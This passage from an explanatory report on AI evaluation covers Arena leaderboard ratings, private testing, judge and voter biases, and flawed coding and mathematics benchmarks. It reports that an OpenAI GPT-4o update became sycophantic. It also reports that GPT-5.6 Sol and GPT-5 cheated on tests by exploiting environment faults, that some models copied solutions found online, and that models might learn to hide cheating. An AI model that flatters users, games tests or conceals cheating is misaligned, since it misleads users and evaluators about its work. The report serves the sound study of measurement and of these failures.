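Liu and colleagues propose replacing the average with a game for three players. One player picks a prompt, the "king" picks a model, and the "rebel" picks a model to challenge it. The king scores between −1 and +1, depending on how clearly its model gives the better answer. The rebel gets the opposite score, or −1 if it picked the same model as the king. The prompt player scores more when the two answers differ clearly in quality, whichever is better.

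In equilibrium, each player mixes its choices so that it can't do better by changing only its own mix. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by switching to that model. Models the king already uses are rated 0, and worse models have negative ratings.

Suppose model P always wins on a coding prompt and model Q always wins on a writing prompt. With one prompt of each type, they are tied. If someone adds eight copies of the coding prompt, P wins 90% of the comparisons, which gives it a lead of about 380 points on Arena's scale. But in the game, the prompt player has the same options with nine identical prompts as with one.

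Copies can still change the rating, because a game can have several equilibria. One standard method for choosing among them starts with equal weight on every prompt, which would put 90% of the weight on coding. Liu and colleagues instead measure how similar the prompts' results are, and give a set of copies the same total weight as a single prompt. Coding and writing then start with 50% each, and P and Q stay tied.

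They tested the method with 17 models and the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 extra prompts, Gemini had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking with 500. Gemini was also the judge, so it may have come first because it preferred its own answers. That doesn't affect the main result that adding copies didn't change its equilibrium rank. Reworded prompts can still change the equilibrium rating, though in their tests it changed gradually.

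Ignoring duplicates also has a drawback. If nine out of ten users want help with code, the equilibrium rating, unlike an average, doesn't take that into account. The prompt player also gains little by picking a task that all the best models do equally badly, even if many users need it.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies on the real site could test many unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified the owners mainly by asking the models who had made them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

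Picking the best of several scores raises a rating partly through luck, as in the earlier example of a developer with 20 versions. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097. The margins of error were mostly 20 points or more, so chance could easily explain the gap between the identical copies and could account for much of the gap between the two 32B versions.

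Their simulation suggests a larger effect, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, an amount the researchers chose. It estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

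LMArena's 11 points are the part of the gain that comes from luck, and fresh votes remove it. But a version that voters really prefer will keep its lead however many people vote. LMArena considers this a genuine improvement, and in a statement quoted by The Decoder called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

That is a good defence if Arena voters want the same things as other users, which Singh and colleagues doubt. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents, and its users include a lot of software developers. Singh and colleagues also cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations, which included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

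### What the votes and prompts are worth

Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of Arena's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. LMArena objected to an estimate of 8.8% for open models, saying the true figure was 40.9%. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Singh and colleagues' similar figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%.

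Old prompts are useful because people ask the same things again. Of the prompts that Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of Arena data in the mix. GPT-4o then compared their answers on Arena-Hard with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

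| Arena data in the mix (%) | Win rate on Arena-Hard (%) | Score on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

If people voted as GPT-4o did, raising the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 rating points. LMArena points out that no people voted in this experiment, so the experiment can't establish a gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU scores that the benefit is specific to Arena, but MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and a model could become much better at conversation in general without improving on it. A better check would use open-ended prompts from outside Arena.

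Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings of the remaining models, because the mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was retired before the change keeps a low rating based mostly on English prompts. Models that beat it in English still get full credit for those wins, although they might lose to it now.

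### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled, because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report on Singh and colleagues' paper, the likely reason was that the version Meta had entered was slightly different from the one it gave to users and was "optimized for conversationality". The leaderboard's operators confirmed that they had helped Meta with tests before the release, and said they had done the same for many other companies.

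Meta privately tested 27 versions and released a different version from the one that was scored, and these two practices had separate effects. Testing many versions can help a company find the one voters like best, and if the company releases that version, users at least get the model that earned the score. If it releases a different one, the score doesn't describe the model users get, even if it was measured perfectly.

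Arena's rules now address this second problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) requires a company whose model appears on the leaderboard before its general release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The April rules also let a company choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. This could have given voters a model with a different style from the one users got. The later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions this option.

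Arena has followed only some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations:

| Recommendation | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Only the company sees the results of private tests |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies can test several, with no stated limit except the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such quota |
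| Show the pairs of models whose results are most uncertain | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than 10 versions at once. The current rule covers every model that the site tested anonymously before release, but it requires only "enough" new votes. Requiring new votes removes gains from luck, though a company can still use private tests to learn what Arena's voters like and publish only the version they liked best.

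### What sways a judge

Voters also respond to things unrelated to an answer's quality. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. For a position bias, the formula becomes

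probability that the left model wins = 1 / (1 + e^(*right* − *left* − *β*))

where *left* and *right* are the models' strengths and *β* is the advantage of being on the left. Arena doesn't report how large it is. If the left answer won 55% of the time between equally good models, *β* would be ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, which is worth about 35 rating points. Showing each model equally often on both sides would balance this out. The advantage from earlier replies is more persistent, because it helps companies whose models take part in more of the chats.

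A correction for style or length can work the same way, by estimating how much extra length or formatting usually helps and subtracting that advantage. Suppose one model leads another by 50 points, and should therefore win 57% of their comparisons, but its answers are longer. If the extra length accounts for 40 of those points, the corrected lead is 10 points, and the expected win rate falls to 51%.

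Correcting a rating for length doesn't necessarily make it fairer. An answer may be longer because it covers an important exception, and a formula that measures only length treats this the same as padding. The formula also can't correct for what it doesn't measure, such as whether the answer is true. Arena introduced its factuality ranking only in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

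Correcting a leaderboard also does not change the training reward. Even when researchers corrected for length during preference tuning in 2024, answers still got worse as optimisation continued. A model that can no longer gain from length may exploit another of the judge's biases, such as a preference for confident wording.

Judge models can share people's biases and add their own. In the olympiad test described earlier, o3-mini marked its own proofs far too generously, though part of this was probably general leniency rather than self-preference. Another judge, o4-mini, favoured solutions by models from its developer, OpenAI. Developers can reduce this risk by using a judge from another company, or several judges, and comparing a sample of their verdicts with human verdicts.

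Early automatic leaderboards had a cruder weakness. In 2024, researchers showed that a program could win most of its comparisons by giving every prompt the same reply, written to confuse the judge. Such a program would be useless to anyone, so its high score was a fault in the judge rather than a matter of taste.

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models with reward models based on millions of its users' votes. AutoEvals can rank a new model without waiting for people to vote, but any bias that Arena hasn't removed from the votes can carry over to the reward models. A developer could also use an automatic judge like this to compare thousands of versions of a model, far more than people could.

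### When voters become harder to please

Even a judge with no bias towards length or position may change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only models whose versions stayed fixed, so model updates couldn't cause a change in the verdicts.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

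This makes sense if people vote "both are bad" when neither answer reaches some minimum standard. Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10. Someone who expects at least 5 will vote for the first, while someone who expects at least 7 will reject both, even though they would still prefer the first if they had to choose.

Part of the change came from the same voters becoming stricter over time. Among voters seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also started out stricter, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. Chen, Zheng and Zhu identified voters by their internet address, which several people can share. They couldn't see the prompts, so they used labels for language, subject and difficulty to check whether people were asking harder questions. The rise remained after these checks.

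Models improved a great deal over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site hardly changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%, because higher expectations roughly cancelled out the better answers.

Developers who train on such votes need to know when people cast them. The same answer might count as acceptable in data from 2023 and unacceptable in data from 2024, and a reward model trained on both would learn from contradictory labels. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest keeping some unchanged models in the comparisons to estimate how far the standard has moved. When they used votes on other models to estimate and correct for each month's change, the average rise for a given model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Comparisons need less correction, at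 least over the months studied, because voters' choice of the better answer stayed stable.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

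OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in what users or the main reward favour. Suppose that a user shares a bad business plan, and that the two rewards score a candid answer and a flattering one as follows:

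| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reward from user feedback | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Total with 80% of the weight on the main reward | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Total with 40% of the weight on the main reward | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Training favours the candid answer under the first set of weights and flattery under the second. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights and calls its explanation an early assessment, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs-up data contributed compared with the other changes.

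OpenAI released the update after it did well on most of the company's benchmarks, including those for behaviour, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. The trial was therefore a poor check on whether the model had learned to please people at the expense of honesty. None of the benchmarks OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.

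Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, had said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between these vague doubts and good results from the benchmarks and the user trial, and it released the model.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help in the business plan example, where the user might like the flattering answer at first and regret it a year later. But long-term satisfaction is harder to use as a reward, because it takes longer to measure and depends on many things besides the model's answer.

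OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a release, as safety problems already could, even if the evidence is only a tester's impression and the user trial went well. OpenAI didn't say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly.

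## Do higher scores on fixed tests still show higher ability?

OpenAI's release tests missed sycophancy because none covered it, but a benchmark can also mislead people about an ability it does measure, especially if its questions stay the same for years. Scores often fall when researchers retest models on new questions, but the models that scored higher on the old questions usually still score higher. Models have also made large gains on new and private mathematics tests. Small leads and exact percentages on fixed tests are much less trustworthy than the general ranking of models.

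A score on a fixed test can rise for at least four reasons that have nothing to do with ability in real work:

| Reason | How the score rises | On new questions of the same type | In similar real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data contained test questions or answers | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Training on the test task | The developer trained the model on similar questions | Gain remains | Gain may shrink or disappear |
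| Faulty items | The test passes incomplete work, or requires details that the question leaves out | Gain disappears if the new questions are sound | Gain disappears |
| Scoring without doing the task | The model exploits a weakness in the test | Gain remains if the weakness does | Gain disappears |

New questions can therefore expose contamination, but a model that has practised the format will do just as well on them.

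### Retesting on new questions

Researchers worried about overused tests long before chatbots. By 2019 they had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same website, a similar period, and the same kind of paid workers with the same instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new photographs, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

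Chance couldn't explain this, because the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is about one point. Either the models had adapted to the old photographs or the new ones were harder. Recht and colleagues separated the two by comparing models. If adaptation were the cause, later models should have lost the most, since they came out of more years of tuning on the same test. Instead, the better models lost slightly less. On average,

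new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

so models with old scores of 70% and 80% would get 57.5% and 68.6%, and the lead would grow from 10 points to 11.1. The order hardly changed. The original winner came third, but its new score was the same as the new winner's to one decimal place.

When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their new photographs, the models scored almost as high as they had on the original test. The drop therefore looks like a difference in difficulty. That is reassuring about the ranking, but it also means that a score like 83% depended on small decisions about which photographs to keep.

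*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) applied the same idea to language models, using GSM1k, a new set of problems written in the style of the older GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little difference. Memorised questions had probably raised only some developers' scores. This makes a ranking less reliable than in the ImageNet case, where all the models lost a similar amount.

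Contamination can also make a model look more human than it is. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports running classic psychology experiments on language models, including tests of conformity, the tendency to go along with other people's answers. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed a conformity effect of 46%, which looked like a replication of the human result. When the researchers replaced the surface content, the effect fell to 4%. The model had probably recognised the original experiment and reproduced its well-known result, although the new content may also have changed how strongly the wrong answers influenced the model.

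### Practising for the test

ImageNet came with training photographs, so all competitors started from the same material. Most language-model benchmarks supply only the test questions, as Chen and colleagues point out, and each developer chooses what to train on. Two models tested on the same benchmark can therefore have had very different amounts of training on material relevant to it.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried to remove this difference. They first compared older and newer models on the exam questions in MMLU. The newer models scored higher than older models pretrained with the same amount of computing, so they appeared to make better use of it. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific material and tested them all again. This time, old and new models followed the same scaling law,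 the curve that relates computing to accuracy.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Both models below used the same amount of computing in pretraining:

| | Older model (%) | Newer model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 45 | 55 |
| After the same extra practice | 58 | 58 |

The older model gains 13 points from the practice and the newer one only 3, which suggests that the newer model had already received most of it. That earlier practice accounts for the newer model's ten-point lead in the first row.

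Before the adjustment, accuracy on MMLU seemed to stay close to chance until models reached a certain amount of computing, and then to jump suddenly. After the adjustment, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. Small models may have learned some of the material but not how to answer that type of question.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' result undermines the claim that a higher MMLU score for the same amount of computing showed a better method of building models. Newer models may still have been better overall, since many of them used more computing, which still brought higher scores. The researchers don't regard training on the test task as malpractice. It can be useful, because a model that learns to handle exam questions may be more helpful to a student revising for an exam.

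### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks were supposed to be harder to game than multiple-choice exams. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model receives a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they released models.

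OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts.

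They found serious flaws in 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem is to make a diagram tool recognise a type of Python annotation. Its tests require a new function with a particular name that isn't in the problem description, so a programmer who fixes the tool but gives the function a different name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The other seven had various faults.

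The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. These were problems that o3 had trouble with, so faults should be most common among them. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, though there may be more among those OpenAI didn't audit. Even 16.4% is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, reported in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

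If no honest solution could pass any of the 82 items, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The successor to a model at 80.9% could then honestly gain at most 2.7 points, even if it were a far better programmer. Faulty items can therefore make progress look smaller than it is, as well as larger.

Faulty test items also give an advantage to models that were trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them check for a setting that the description doesn't explicitly require, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about this setting from a later version of the software. A model without that information could write a good solution and still fail. Contamination and faulty items therefore reinforce each other, because remembering the original solution helps more when the description leaves more out.

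Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. This doesn't show that the gain came from memory, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems. OpenAI also prompted its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce the original solution or exact wording of at least some problems. So all three had seen test material in training. But OpenAI did not measure how much this exposure raised each model's score, and its evidence does not fully support its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark.

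Scores from different dates may not be comparable, even if the questions have no flaws. When Epoch upgraded its testing software, or harness, for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly. The harness had a similar effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### The replacement had the same trouble

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It has 731 public problems in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on these problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

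In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious problems. AI agents under human supervision then investigated these problems and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each problem and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

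Some faults cause good work to fail, such as tests that demand unstated details and descriptions that mislead the model. Others let bad work pass because the tests check too little of what the problem requires. The engineers chose this second kind as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Both kinds affect the overall score, so the score alone does not show whether it is too high or too low.

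The top score of 80.3% means passing about 587 problems. The engineers found no fatal fault in 482, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 of the 249 problems they called broken. Tests that check too little could explain about 69 of those passes. For at least 36 others, the engineers thought the main fault lay elsewhere, for instance in the description. The model may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered the original code. The engineers may also have been too strict, since they called more problems broken than the agents did.

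### Repairing a benchmark

Epoch AI dealt with a similar discovery by correcting its benchmark, FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The benchmark has a base set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller research-level set, Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but had people check them all before it changed any scores.

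The final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes in the corrected version, released on 12 June:

| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed similar.

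Scores from before and after the repair are therefore results on two different tests. *The Epoch Brief* doesn't give any model's score on both. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that draws on several leaderboards, gives GPT-5.5's Tier 4 scores as about 35.4% before the repair and 72.5% after it. These figures are second-hand, but they are useful for working out how a repair can affect scores.

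Epoch makes two Tier 4 problems public and scores models on the others. If it did the same before the repair, the score of 35.4% was 17 right answers out of 48. The repair would have helped GPT-5.5 most if it had failed all the problems that Epoch removed and all those that Epoch corrected, and then got every corrected one right:

| | Right answers | Problems | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 17 | 48 | 35 |
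| After removing seven problems | 17 | 41 | 41 |
| After correcting 12 more | 29 | 41 | 71 |

The repair could account for nearly all of the increase only in this extreme case. Even then, the score would be slightly below the reported 72.5%, so luck in a new run, different settings or an inaccurate figure probably also played a part. Someone who saw the two scores without knowing about the repair might think the model had become twice as good at research mathematics in a few weeks.

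### Points without doing the task

A model that earns points without solving the problems can make a test's scores misleading, even if the questions are sound and nobody has leaked them. METR (2026) ran into this difficulty in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long skilled people take to complete it.

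METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model that it had tested with the same standard software. The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
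|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave it out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | over 270 | not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so the same ten attempts could show that these tasks are longer than the horizon, equal to it or shorter.

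None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

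The same results could also place GPT-5.6 Sol behind a competitor or far ahead of it, depending on this choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's figure and less than Claude Mythos's, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. This approach was sensible, but some of those scores could have similar problems. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says that this review didn't change its conclusions.

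Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes a more direct way to measure cheating. Zhong and colleagues gave models coding tests that contradicted themselves, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases, the highest rate they found. That rate may not apply to ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists and may be easier. METR thinks the rate also depends on the exact wording of the instructions.

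Models that can search the web may also find test material online, even if it was never in their training data. Reiter cites an experiment by Han and colleagues in which some models' scores on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15% when the researchers blocked a website that held some of the test data. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions instead of working them out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

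Training on tasks with such weaknesses also rewards any cheating that goes undetected. If testers later detect less cheating, the model may have become more honest or merely better at hiding it. For this reason, METR says it could become more concerned if future models show much less bad behaviour.

### Which claims about progress hold up?

The faults in these benchmarks most undermine claims about absolute ability. A score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that a model can fix four out of five real bugs, and 35% on the old FrontierMath did not mean that GPT-5.5 could solve only a third of the benchmark's problems.

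Rankings have been more stable than scores. Models ranked in almost the same order on the new ImageNet photographs, and in a similar order after the repair of FrontierMath. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that scores on many language benchmarks rise and fall together, as if one general ability accounted for most of the differences between models. But they also cite studies in which rankings varied a lot between benchmarks, even those testing similar abilities, and agreed more once testers had given every model the same fine-tuning.

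Agreement between tests is also weaker evidence of general ability when all the tests are well known, because a developer who trains a model to do well on ten such tests will raise all ten scores. The evidence is stronger if a model that leads on the well-known tests also leads on one its developer has never seen.

The claim that models have improved a great deal has the best support, because the known faults are too small to explain the largest gains. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose by 57 points in eight months. Even if the best model at the start failed all 249 problems that the engineers called broken, and the best model at the end passed them all for bad reasons, that would explain only 34 points. The other 23 must come from problems in which the engineers found no fatal fault. Contamination or copying could account for some of those points, so the case for progress is weaker in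 coding than in mathematics.

The first models tested on FrontierMath, in November 2024, solved less than 2% of the problems, according to Digital Applied. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. Even if the early models had given the right answer to every problem that Epoch later corrected, they would have scored about 44% on the new version, so the corrections can't explain the rise from 44% to 87%.

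Leaked problems are not a very likely explanation either. Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 problems. OpenAI helped pay for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the unpublished problems, so readers should be cautious about OpenAI's own results. But Claude Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, a competitor without that access. Developers could still train models on similar problems, as they could for any well-known benchmark.

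New problems are a stronger check of ability. In June 2026, Scientific American reported on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that a team had collected from mathematicians in many fields. Paid experts spent two days at Harvard grading the models' proofs, and counted a proof as basically correct if it had only minor, easily repaired flaws. The best model got six or seven right, depending on how the experts treated a borderline answer. Ten problems are too few to rank models that are close together. But the experts graded without an answer key or automatic test, and the result fits the high scores on the 2026 olympiad.

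People's use of the models suggests the same thing. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians who credit a model with part of a proof have no stake in its benchmark scores. But some of the increase may come from mathematicians being more willing to admit using AI, and an acknowledgement doesn't show that the mathematics is correct.

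## Can a benchmark be designed so that optimising for it improves the model?

A developer can raise a score by building a better model or by preparing its existing one for the test. Preparation often takes less effort, so an evaluator who wants better models has to make preparation less worthwhile. Two theoretical papers from 2026 suggest ways to do this. In one, the evaluator gives every model the same preparation before the test, and in the other, developers don't know what the test will contain. Both papers offer proofs, but their evidence comes from small models and simulated developers rather than from companies competing on a real leaderboard.

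### Why rivals keep training for the test

In Chen and colleagues' model of a leaderboard, developers gain from a higher rank but pay for any training aimed at the benchmark. Each developer knows how good its own and its rivals' models are when it decides how much of this training to do.

Suppose that models A and B would score 80 and 79 without any such training. Each added point costs 1, the higher score wins a prize of 10, and A wins ties. The developers simultaneously choose how many points to add, so an outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) only if neither would want to change its choice after seeing the other's.

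If neither developer buys any training, B's developer will wish it had bought 1.1 points, which would have won the prize and left a profit of 8.9. If B's developer does buy them, A's developer will wish it had bought 0.1 points to tie and win. B's developer would then want to buy a little more, and so on. Once A's developer has bought 9 points and raised A's score to 89, B's developer would have to spend more than the prize to beat A, so it does better by buying nothing, which means A's developer has wasted the 9 points it bought.

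No other pair of choices is stable either. Any money the loser spends is wasted, so in a stable outcome it must have spent nothing. If B loses, A has no reason to spend anything, and B could have won for just over 1. If A loses, B will have bought only enough to pass 80, and A could have matched it for a fraction of a point.

Chen and colleagues prove that no stable outcome exists if some developer could overtake the model ranked above its own for less than the extra reward. If overtaking costs too much at every rank, the only stable outcome is that nobody buys extra training and the models rank by ability. In their analysis, then, either the leaderboard settles on the right order or the developers never stop competing. Overtaking is cheapest when scores are close together, as they are on a benchmark that all the leading models have nearly mastered, or on one so hard that they all do badly.

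The incentive to overtake a rival also depends on how rewards fall with rank. Developers compete hardest for first place if only the top model is rewarded, and for tenth place if the top ten are rewarded equally. If rewards fell gradually, no developer would gain much by moving up one place, but evaluators can't arrange this because customers and investors provide the rewards.

The proof covers only definite choices. If the developers in the example choose at random, as people do in rock, paper, scissors, there is a stable outcome, where neither can gain by changing its own odds. Each buys nothing 10% of the time and otherwise aims for a score between 80 and 89, with every score in that range equally likely. Allowing random choices doesn't make the leaderboard look any better, because B wins 49.5% of the time although its model is worse, and the two developers together spend an average of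 9 to compete for a prize of 10.

### Giving every model the same practice

In a study of training on the test task, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same material before comparing them. Chen and colleagues call this tune-before-test and examine how it affects developers' incentives.

It works because practice has diminishing returns. Suppose that after *e* units of training, A scores 90 − 10/(1 + *e*) and B scores 88 − 9/(1 + *e*). They start at 80 and 79, as before, but A can never quite reach 90 and B can never quite reach 88. The evaluator now gives both models the same training, and B's developer considers buying more:

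| Training given to both | A's score | B's score | Extra training B needs to catch A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 79 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 85 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 85 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 88 | 86.2 | No amount is enough |

Without tuning, a tiny amount of practice can change the order. After four units, B can't catch up however much its developer spends.

Chen and colleagues prove that enough tuning always produces a stable outcome in which nobody buys extra training and the models rank by ability. They assume that:

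- with equal training, the abler model scores higher;
- more training never lowers a score, but each unit adds no more than the one before, and the score eventually levels off;
- the extra training that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises;
- the cost of training rises without limit, and each unit costs at least as much as the one before;
- ties don't favour the weaker model.

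They also leave out measurement noise, so in practice a developer might still gamble on a lucky score.

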